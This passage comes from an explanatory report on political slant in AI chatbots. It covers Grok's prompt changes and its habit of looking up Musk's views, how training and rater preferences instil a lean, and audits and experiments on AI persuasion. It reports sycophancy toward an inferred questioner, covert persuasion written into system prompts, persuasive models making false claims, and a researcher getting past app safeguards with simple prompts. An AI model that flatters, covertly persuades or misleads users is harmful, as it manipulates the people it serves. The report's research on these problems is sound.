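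The Decoder describes similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. When AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York, it looked at the polls and then at Musk's posts, and found that the latest posts didn't mention the election. It then wrote that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not cite Musk.

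No known instruction told Grok to do this. Its prompt asked for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and Willison suspected that the model had inferred the behavior on its own. xAI agreed, in an explanation that Willison reproduces. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that because xAI had made it, it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added lines telling Grok not to take its views from xAI or Musk and to "provide your own reasoned perspective".

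If that explanation is correct, an owner's opinions can enter a chatbot's answers without anyone at the company asking for it. People reading the published prompt would have had no warning of this behaviour, but it was spotted in the search log within days. A user who saw only the one-word answer would not have known where it came from.

### The *New York Times* test

All four incidents involved something conspicuous, such as an incriminating line, a bizarre reply or Musk's name in a search. Other changes were less obvious. To notice one of them, a person had to know the subject and remember Grok's earlier answers. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler noticed Grok had started to repeat familiar arguments against mainstream climate science, which earlier versions had not done in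 the same way.

*The New York Times* looked for such shifts systematically in 2025. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets programmers send requests directly to the model, and each time supplied a different system prompt that xAI had used in the preceding months. This let them compare answers to the same questions under successive instructions, instead of relying on answers that users had happened to post.

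One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the 6 July prompt, which contained the "politically incorrect" line, Grok answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. This answer was about the number of incidents, while the June answer was about deaths, so a reader who saw only one would have had an incomplete picture.

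By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. The shift was uneven. After the antisemitic posts, xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" line and the answers swung markedly left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. A few days later, new instructions told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and the answers moved right again. On 8 July Grok said the number of genders was potentially infinite, but on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

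That example was not typical of Grok's answers on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Grok still leaned left on these, and heise online reports that its answers overall had moved further left. The same instruction thus had different effects on different subjects. In a post quoted by Maginative, Musk complained that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, and blamed "garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He meant the underlying model, which only further training can change.

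The best evidence that the prompts caused the lean comes from "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. But the test shows only how many answers moved, not how far, and its 41 survey questions cover a small part of what people ask. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether such answers change readers' minds.

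xAI describes its aims as political neutrality and being "maximally truth-seeking". It has a reasonable argument that a push to the right can bring a chatbot closer to the centre, since Brookings, an American research institute, agrees that chatbots have historically skewed liberal. This could justify the direction of the changes. It is harder to apply to an episode described by New England Public Media (2025), in which a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. The question has no neutral answer, and the owner's preference replaced the model's.

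### What published prompts leave out

Publishing Grok's prompts let anyone read the July lines before the worst posts appeared, and a record of past prompts makes a test like the *Times*'s much easier to run. Few other operators published as much. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025. xAI's GitHub collection covered Grok's website, its bot on X and some text that the company inserts ahead of requests through the API. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude website and phone apps, but not for its API. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published none for their leading systems.

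But readers have to trust that the published file matches the one in use. Willison pointed out that the wording blamed for the July posts was missing from xAI's published history. He noted that staff updated the collection by hand and recommended posting new prompts automatically. That would show changes to the main file sooner, though it could still miss instructions that other software adds. Even a complete prompt would not show how search results are ranked or what raters rewarded in post-training. Prompts are a small part of transparency, as the Future of Life Institute's wider safety grades reflect. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a D for information sharing and an F overall.

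People look for the instruction behind a chatbot's reply when the reply is unexpected, and the crude changes of 2025 produced many such replies. But if a prompt told a chatbot to mention the cost to employers whenever wages came up, each answer could be accurate and relevant, and only a comparison of many answers, like the *Times*'s, would reveal the slant. The known incidents were the easiest to catch, so they are a poor guide to how often operators change political answers.

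### Grok in late 2026

By March 2026, Grok's slant had become a selling point. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes Musk and other X users promoting Grok 4.20 with side-by-side comparisons against rival chatbots. People who choose Grok for this reason at least know that its answers are meant to differ. But that June, *The Washington Post* asked several chatbots political questions and found that all of them, including Grok, leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

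A test in October gave the opposite result for Grok 4.7, released the month before. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked it through the API whom to vote for in 479 races in the US midterm elections. It required a single name, allowed web searches and asked about each race three times. According to the counts from Convovo's data in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), Grok refused 375 of the 1,437 requests. It chose a Democrat or a Republican 1,038 times, and 952 of those choices, or 92%, were Republicans. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a Democrat or a Republican, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time.

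Grok's preference depended heavily on web search. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. With access, it cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without searching, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of the 30 races. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was largely built into the trained model, while Grok's depended on its search terms and sources. This may also help explain why the October result differed from the *Post*'s, though the two tests used different questions and probably different versions of Grok.

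Ordinary users would not normally have received these recommendations, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. OpenAI made this point in its reply, and Grok's operator did not respond in time for the original report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). But Parikh said he got similar recommendations from the apps after bypassing their safeguards with simple prompts.

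Convovo also found that one API request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens, or roughly 900 English words, that the researchers had not written and could neither see nor remove. These tokens may be hidden instructions, but they need not be political or even secret, since xAI had published some of its API insertions in 2025. They could hold far more text than the single line that caused trouble in February 2025.

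## Training a political lean into a model, and measuring it

Convovo's election test suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol's preference for Democrats came largely from its training. An operator can't remove such a lean by deleting a line from the system prompt. A lean can enter at any stage of training.

### What the model reads

Much of a model's training text comes from the web, and the people who assemble it decide which sites to include and what to filter out. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three models whose training text is public. The researchers used other language models to sort samples of the text into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. In the main collection used to train the model OLMo 3, 3.8%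 of documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right.

Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the training text closely matched those in the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already showed this match before post-training. Eight issues are too few to prove that the text caused the positions, though it would be surprising if it had no influence. The uneven counts of left- and right-leaning text don't show that anyone selected the text unfairly either, since the web may contain more left-leaning writing.

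Governments can also influence a model without any contact with its operator. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million documents in an open collection of Chinese web text matched passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These documents made up 1.64% of the collection, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of them came from known government or news sites, so an operator that blocked those sites would still collect most of this material.

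The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on the scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one denied it and cited the country's "people's democracy".

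### Example answers and raters' choices

Post-training usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. In OLMo 3's case, 97% of these examples were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one, a larger imbalance than in its web text.

An operator that wants a model to lean politically can fine-tune it on slanted examples. The researcher David Rozado made two experimental models this way, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says his work showed that light fine-tuning could move a model to any chosen point on the political spectrum. The technique is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model on answers written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative.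 The purpose was to make the model more even-handed by labelling the slant of each answer and later asking for an "unbiased" one.

In the next stage, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The training software converts their choices into a score for each answer, called a reward and written *r*. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

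P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. The formula also means that the gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer *a*.

Training then changes the model so that it earns higher rewards, but with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the model could end up producing odd text that happens to score well. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can no longer help, which means that the reward minus β times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the optimal policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the model's possible answers:

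new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose a model asked about raising the minimum wage is equally likely to give answer A, which dwells on workers' gains, or answer B, which dwells on lost jobs. Raters prefer A 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so the model then gives A about 98% of the time.

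The size of β makes a large difference. This table shows how often the trained model would give answer A, starting from an even split:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that they differ only in slant, that the rewards capture raters' preferences exactly and that training continues to the optimum. In practice, raters also care about accuracy and clarity, perhaps more than about slant, and developers often stop training early. The 98% therefore illustrates how a modest preference can grow, but it is a poor forecast for any particular chatbot.

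The formula also uses a single score for everyone. If six raters in ten always prefer A and the other four always prefer B, the software records a mild overall preference for A. The optimal model then almost never gives the answer that 40% of the raters wanted. This can happen even if no rater has a political motive, because they may choose A for seeming kinder or better written.

Operators use similar methods to reduce a lean. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait, quoted in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Phan and colleagues used a second model to score answers from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and gave the highest reward to a 3. With about 1,000 training prompts, they greatly reduced the differences in how a small model treated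 matched left-wing and right-wing subjects. An operator could presumably train in a lean with as little training by giving the highest reward to a 2 or a 4.

### Topics the Chinese government restricts

The clearest evidence of political leans that reflect someone's policy comes from Chinese models. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each.

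Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36% and Ernie Bot 32%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese training text could explain part of the gap, because censors have already removed much of the material about protests. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when asked in English, and the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. A fourth Chinese model, ChatGLM, came out before the 2023 rules and refused only 10% of questions. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low refusal rate.

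A more recent experiment changed only the country in the request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who often tolerate criticism but suppress anything that could bring people onto the streets. General caution about politics probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

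The pattern also appeared in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This suggests that at least some of the restrictions are part of the trained model and would remain in any copy, although Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of training from those of filters added later.

A national lean can take forms other than refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models treat opposing countries in international conflicts. Two models in the Qwen3.5 series, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the premise of a scenario for one country but not the other in 22% and 14% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Western models also differ from one another. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and found significant differences over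 progressive values even among American models.

### Why political quizzes mislead

Many researchers have measured a model's political lean by giving it the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The possible answers are strongly agree, agree, disagree and strongly disagree, with no neutral option.

Models often don't pick an option when given a multiple-choice political question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had forced a choice with instructions such as "please choose one of the following". Without such instructions, four of the ten models they tested never picked an option. Most of the unusable answers they examined gave arguments for both sides. A study that forces a choice therefore measures which side the model picks under pressure,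 not the discussion an ordinary user would have received.

Small changes in wording also moved the results. GPT-3.5 appeared much further left when asked to "state" its opinion than when asked how it "perceives" a statement. The distance between its highest and lowest results was greater than the distance the test put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece, the two models they studied switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with about a third of the statements. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every rewording of the multiple-choice question, so the test may have identified a general direction even though the exact position meant little.

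Those models are now obsolete, but *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found a related problem in six newer ones. On 500 survey questions that divide American voters, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. The figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the person asking added a sentence saying they were a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when they said they were a progressive Democrat.

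Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models tailor their answers to whoever seems to be asking, and that a bare list of survey questions suggests a left-leaning academic is asking. When asked which answer the unnamed questioner wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right, but this is weaker evidence because there were only six models and the starting lean is part of both measurements. The main result, however, is large and appeared in every model. It matters for chatbots with memory, which may already store facts about a user's politics and could lean left for one user and right for another.

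### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

In late 2025, both companies published tests that replace the quiz with requests closer to those of real users. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The questions on border policy, for example, include one about the costs of an open border and another that describes migration as an invasion.

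A model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI's older models scored at worst 0.138, and its GPT-5 models did about 30% better. Answers were close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on charged ones. OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure counts all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure what share of political answers are biased. Even 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000. The test also left out answers that depend on web search, and web search had a large effect on Grok's choices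 in Convovo's test.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests, each with one request from the left and one from the right, such as requests for persuasive essays on opposite sides of health policy. A model scored well on even-handedness if it gave both sides similar depth, effort and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

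Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. On a smaller sample, GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4's answers, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that hadn't done what the user asked. High agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but the graders could still share a political lean.

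### Slant as readers see it

In the freesystems essay *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall argues against companies grading their own models for political lean, because a model with a lean may be unable to detect it and the public is unlikely to trust the result anyway. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer instead had 10,007 Americans judge 24 models' answers to questions on 30 political topics, without telling them which model had written each answer. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments.

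Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans. In a later run, with models released by late summer 2025, readers judged Grok the most left-leaning.

Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic measured whether a model helps both sides when asked, while the readers judged its answer to an open question. A model could write excellent essays for either party and still favour one by default. The readers' judgments show only what Americans perceive as slanted, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who has the facts wrong. Hall and his colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that depend mainly on values.

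### Tests from 2026

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, looked for bias that a reader of one answer would miss. They used 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles in American politics, such as gun control and the Second Amendment, and asked models to argue for and against each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of specific doctrines and movements.

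The test scores consistency and helpfulness separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model that hedges everything treats both sides alike but helps neither, and one that argues enthusiastically for any cause is helpful but may use more loaded language for one side. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest of the leading models on consistency of tone and framing, at 47%. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and Grok 4.3 scored 25%. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness made Claude's tone more consistent but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

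These scores depend on which pairs are used. Christianity and Islam, for example, have different histories and current politics, so a fair critic might not say the same about each. The test counts such differences as bias unless the judge model classifies them otherwise.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the one exception in *The Washington Post*'s 2026 test of six chatbots, in which even Grok leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases, while GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Gemini also did best with readers in a 2025 test of balance that used a quite different method.

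Most of these tests are about American politics, and their results may not apply elsewhere. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters before Japan's 2026 election. All five steered voters with left-leaning views toward the Japanese Communist Party, which a score on an American left–right scale would not have predicted. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading method to several languages, and according to its full title, neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt.

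### Can a chatbot be neutral about the death penalty?

All of these tests depend on some idea of what a neutral answer would be, and Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The difficulty shows in Hall's study, where readers rated models' answers on whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty. They judged an answer from Qwen left-slanted, one from Gemini neutral and one from Amazon's Nova right-slanted.

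An operator could aim for balance by giving abolition and retention of the death penalty equal space and equally good arguments. Roughly this approach would score well on the paired tests. But part of the dispute is factual, including whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people. If the research clearly favoured one side on one of these points, equal treatment would mislead the reader. Google's Gemini made this mistake in February 2024, when a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more and it left the matter to individual judgment.

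The operator could instead have the model report the research as it stands. The answer would then help one side, and supporters of the other would probably call it slanted. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fulay and others in which training models to be truthful made them lean further left. This may be because the facts at issue favoured the left, or because the training data did. If the facts did, removing the lean would make the model less accurate. Evidence also cannot settle moral questions, such as whether a murderer deserves to die.

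The model could also refuse to take sides on the death penalty. Its answer would still have to mention either wrongful convictions or victims' families first, and a user who asked for a recommendation wouldn't get one. OpenAI's test counts an unjustified refusal as bias. Hall adds that neutrality tends to favour the status quo, which in a country that still has the death penalty means keeping it.

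Balance also depends on whose opinions the operator is balancing. The midpoint between Republicans and Democrats is not the midpoint of opinion worldwide. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus, and suggest training models on the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending policy. In one version, language models play the members, which could bring back the lean the assembly was meant to correct.

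OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT should be objective by default and leave the user in control. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that a user's settings for tone and style "don't change the facts", only how the chatbot communicates them. This aim is reasonable and leaves more of the choice to the user than a fixed editorial line would. But an answer can be factually correct and still lean politically through what it emphasises, and OpenAI's own test marks down one-sided coverage for this reason.

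Some answers are less slanted than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. Democrats, Republicans and independents in Hall's study all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality. Hall wants models to lay out the trade-offs when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is very hard, and asks operators to publish how they do it. For the death penalty, an operator could say that its model reports the research on deterrence even when one party dislikes the result, and takes no position on whether anyone deserves to be executed. Users could then check the model's answers against that policy.

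## Experiments on whether a slanted chatbot changes people's views

A chatbot's slant matters politically only if it changes what people think or how they vote. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether it does by randomly assigning people to a slanted model or a comparison group and then asking their opinions. Some models argued openly for one side, while others had a hidden slant, like one an operator could set in a secret system prompt. The measured effects range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Their size seems to depend mostly on whether people actually discussed the disputed topic, and less on whether the slant was hidden.

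### Slanted help that most people thought was balanced

An early experiment used a writing assistant that suggests how to continue a sentence as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest got suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. For half of these people, the model had hidden instructions to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad.

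Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in its favour. They may simply have accepted convenient text, so the researchers also surveyed participants' opinions after the task. Among those with the favourable assistant, 45% called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The task took about six minutes on average, so the result shows an immediate effect, but not whether it lasts.

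Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with more divisive questions, including whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, their two experiments had more than 2,500 participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position afterward than people who didn't. This was true even of people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them was apparently enough. About three quarters of those who had AI help called it "reasonable and balanced".

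The researchers had slanted both assistants on purpose. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested models that favoured one side without being instructed to. They recruited 935 registered American voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates, and 695 of them had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers asked the models to discuss the candidates' policies but not to persuade anyone. All three models consistently favoured Biden.

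Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100% between the two candidates to show which way they leaned. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This was a net change by two to four people in a hundred, since each person in a hundred who switches sides adds two points to a lead and each undecided person who picks the leader adds one. Potter and colleagues could not tell which features of the conversations caused the change. The models' slant is one possible cause, but some participants may have learned accurate facts that they would have found persuasive from any source.

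Nearly 20% of Trump's initial supporters became less supportive of him, while Biden's supporters did not change significantly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found a similar asymmetry when researchers told a model to argue for or against people's existing views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but never raised it.

Two more studies found that people moved toward the model's views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) report that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured position. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues gave one model a far-left ideology and another a far-right one. According to Potter and colleagues, each model shifted people's decisions on unfamiliar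 topics toward its own ideology.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults to compare the effects of several methods an operator could use to change minds. Participants talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

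Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects in points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. An average gain of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't move. Someone who moves from 10 to 20 is still firmly opposed and will probably vote as before, so a ten-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of votes change.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in training computation. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 points for the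 leading companies' models. With this method, a small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The prompt also made a difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. The best predictor of success was the number of checkable claims a model made, whether or not they were true.

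This emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people's views by 15.9 points, and the views of those who initially disagreed by 26.5, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

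### How much personal information helps

In experiments, knowledge of each user has made political arguments only slightly more persuasive, although Yeung's concept of the hypernudge suggests it would be an operator's greatest advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on conversations labelled with nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, or about 5%, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

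These experiments gave the models much less personal information than a real chatbot's memory may contain. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for a year about a divorce or a debt has revealed more than their age and party, and may also trust it more than a survey participant with no such history would. But the researchers did give the models the facts that campaigns usually want, along with each person's own explanation of their opinion, and this information barely made the models more persuasive. People who think political persuasion depends on detailed profiles now have the burden of proof.

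### Voters and expert persuaders

Elections are a harder test than policy proposals, because most people know more about a presidential candidate than about a proposal. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A conversation of about six minutes moved American participants by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

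Participants' views shifted even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, they knew the model would try to persuade them. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found larger effects than those of campaign advertisements, in tests of seven newer models with 19,145 people.

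By 2026, models were also more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

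The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The models were also better at getting people to act. People could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

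Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

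In nearly all of this research, people agree to discuss a topic the researchers chose, which few chatbot users do in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to reproduce normal use. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and most of the other features people expect. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who could import their preferences if they already used another chatbot. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service before the experiment began in August 2026.

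The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and because it can come up naturally in conversations about work, money or AI. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of basic income for eight weeks
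- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without that instruction
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation, during the final survey, in which a chatbot openly argued against their view

The covert instruction, added to the system prompt, told the model to include a sentence or two for or against basic income when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The model was to do this at most once per conversation, "briefly, and only when it fits organically". The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject they liked.

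In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares each form of persuasion with no persuasion, in three units.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same average, in points on the 1–5 scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
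| Support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

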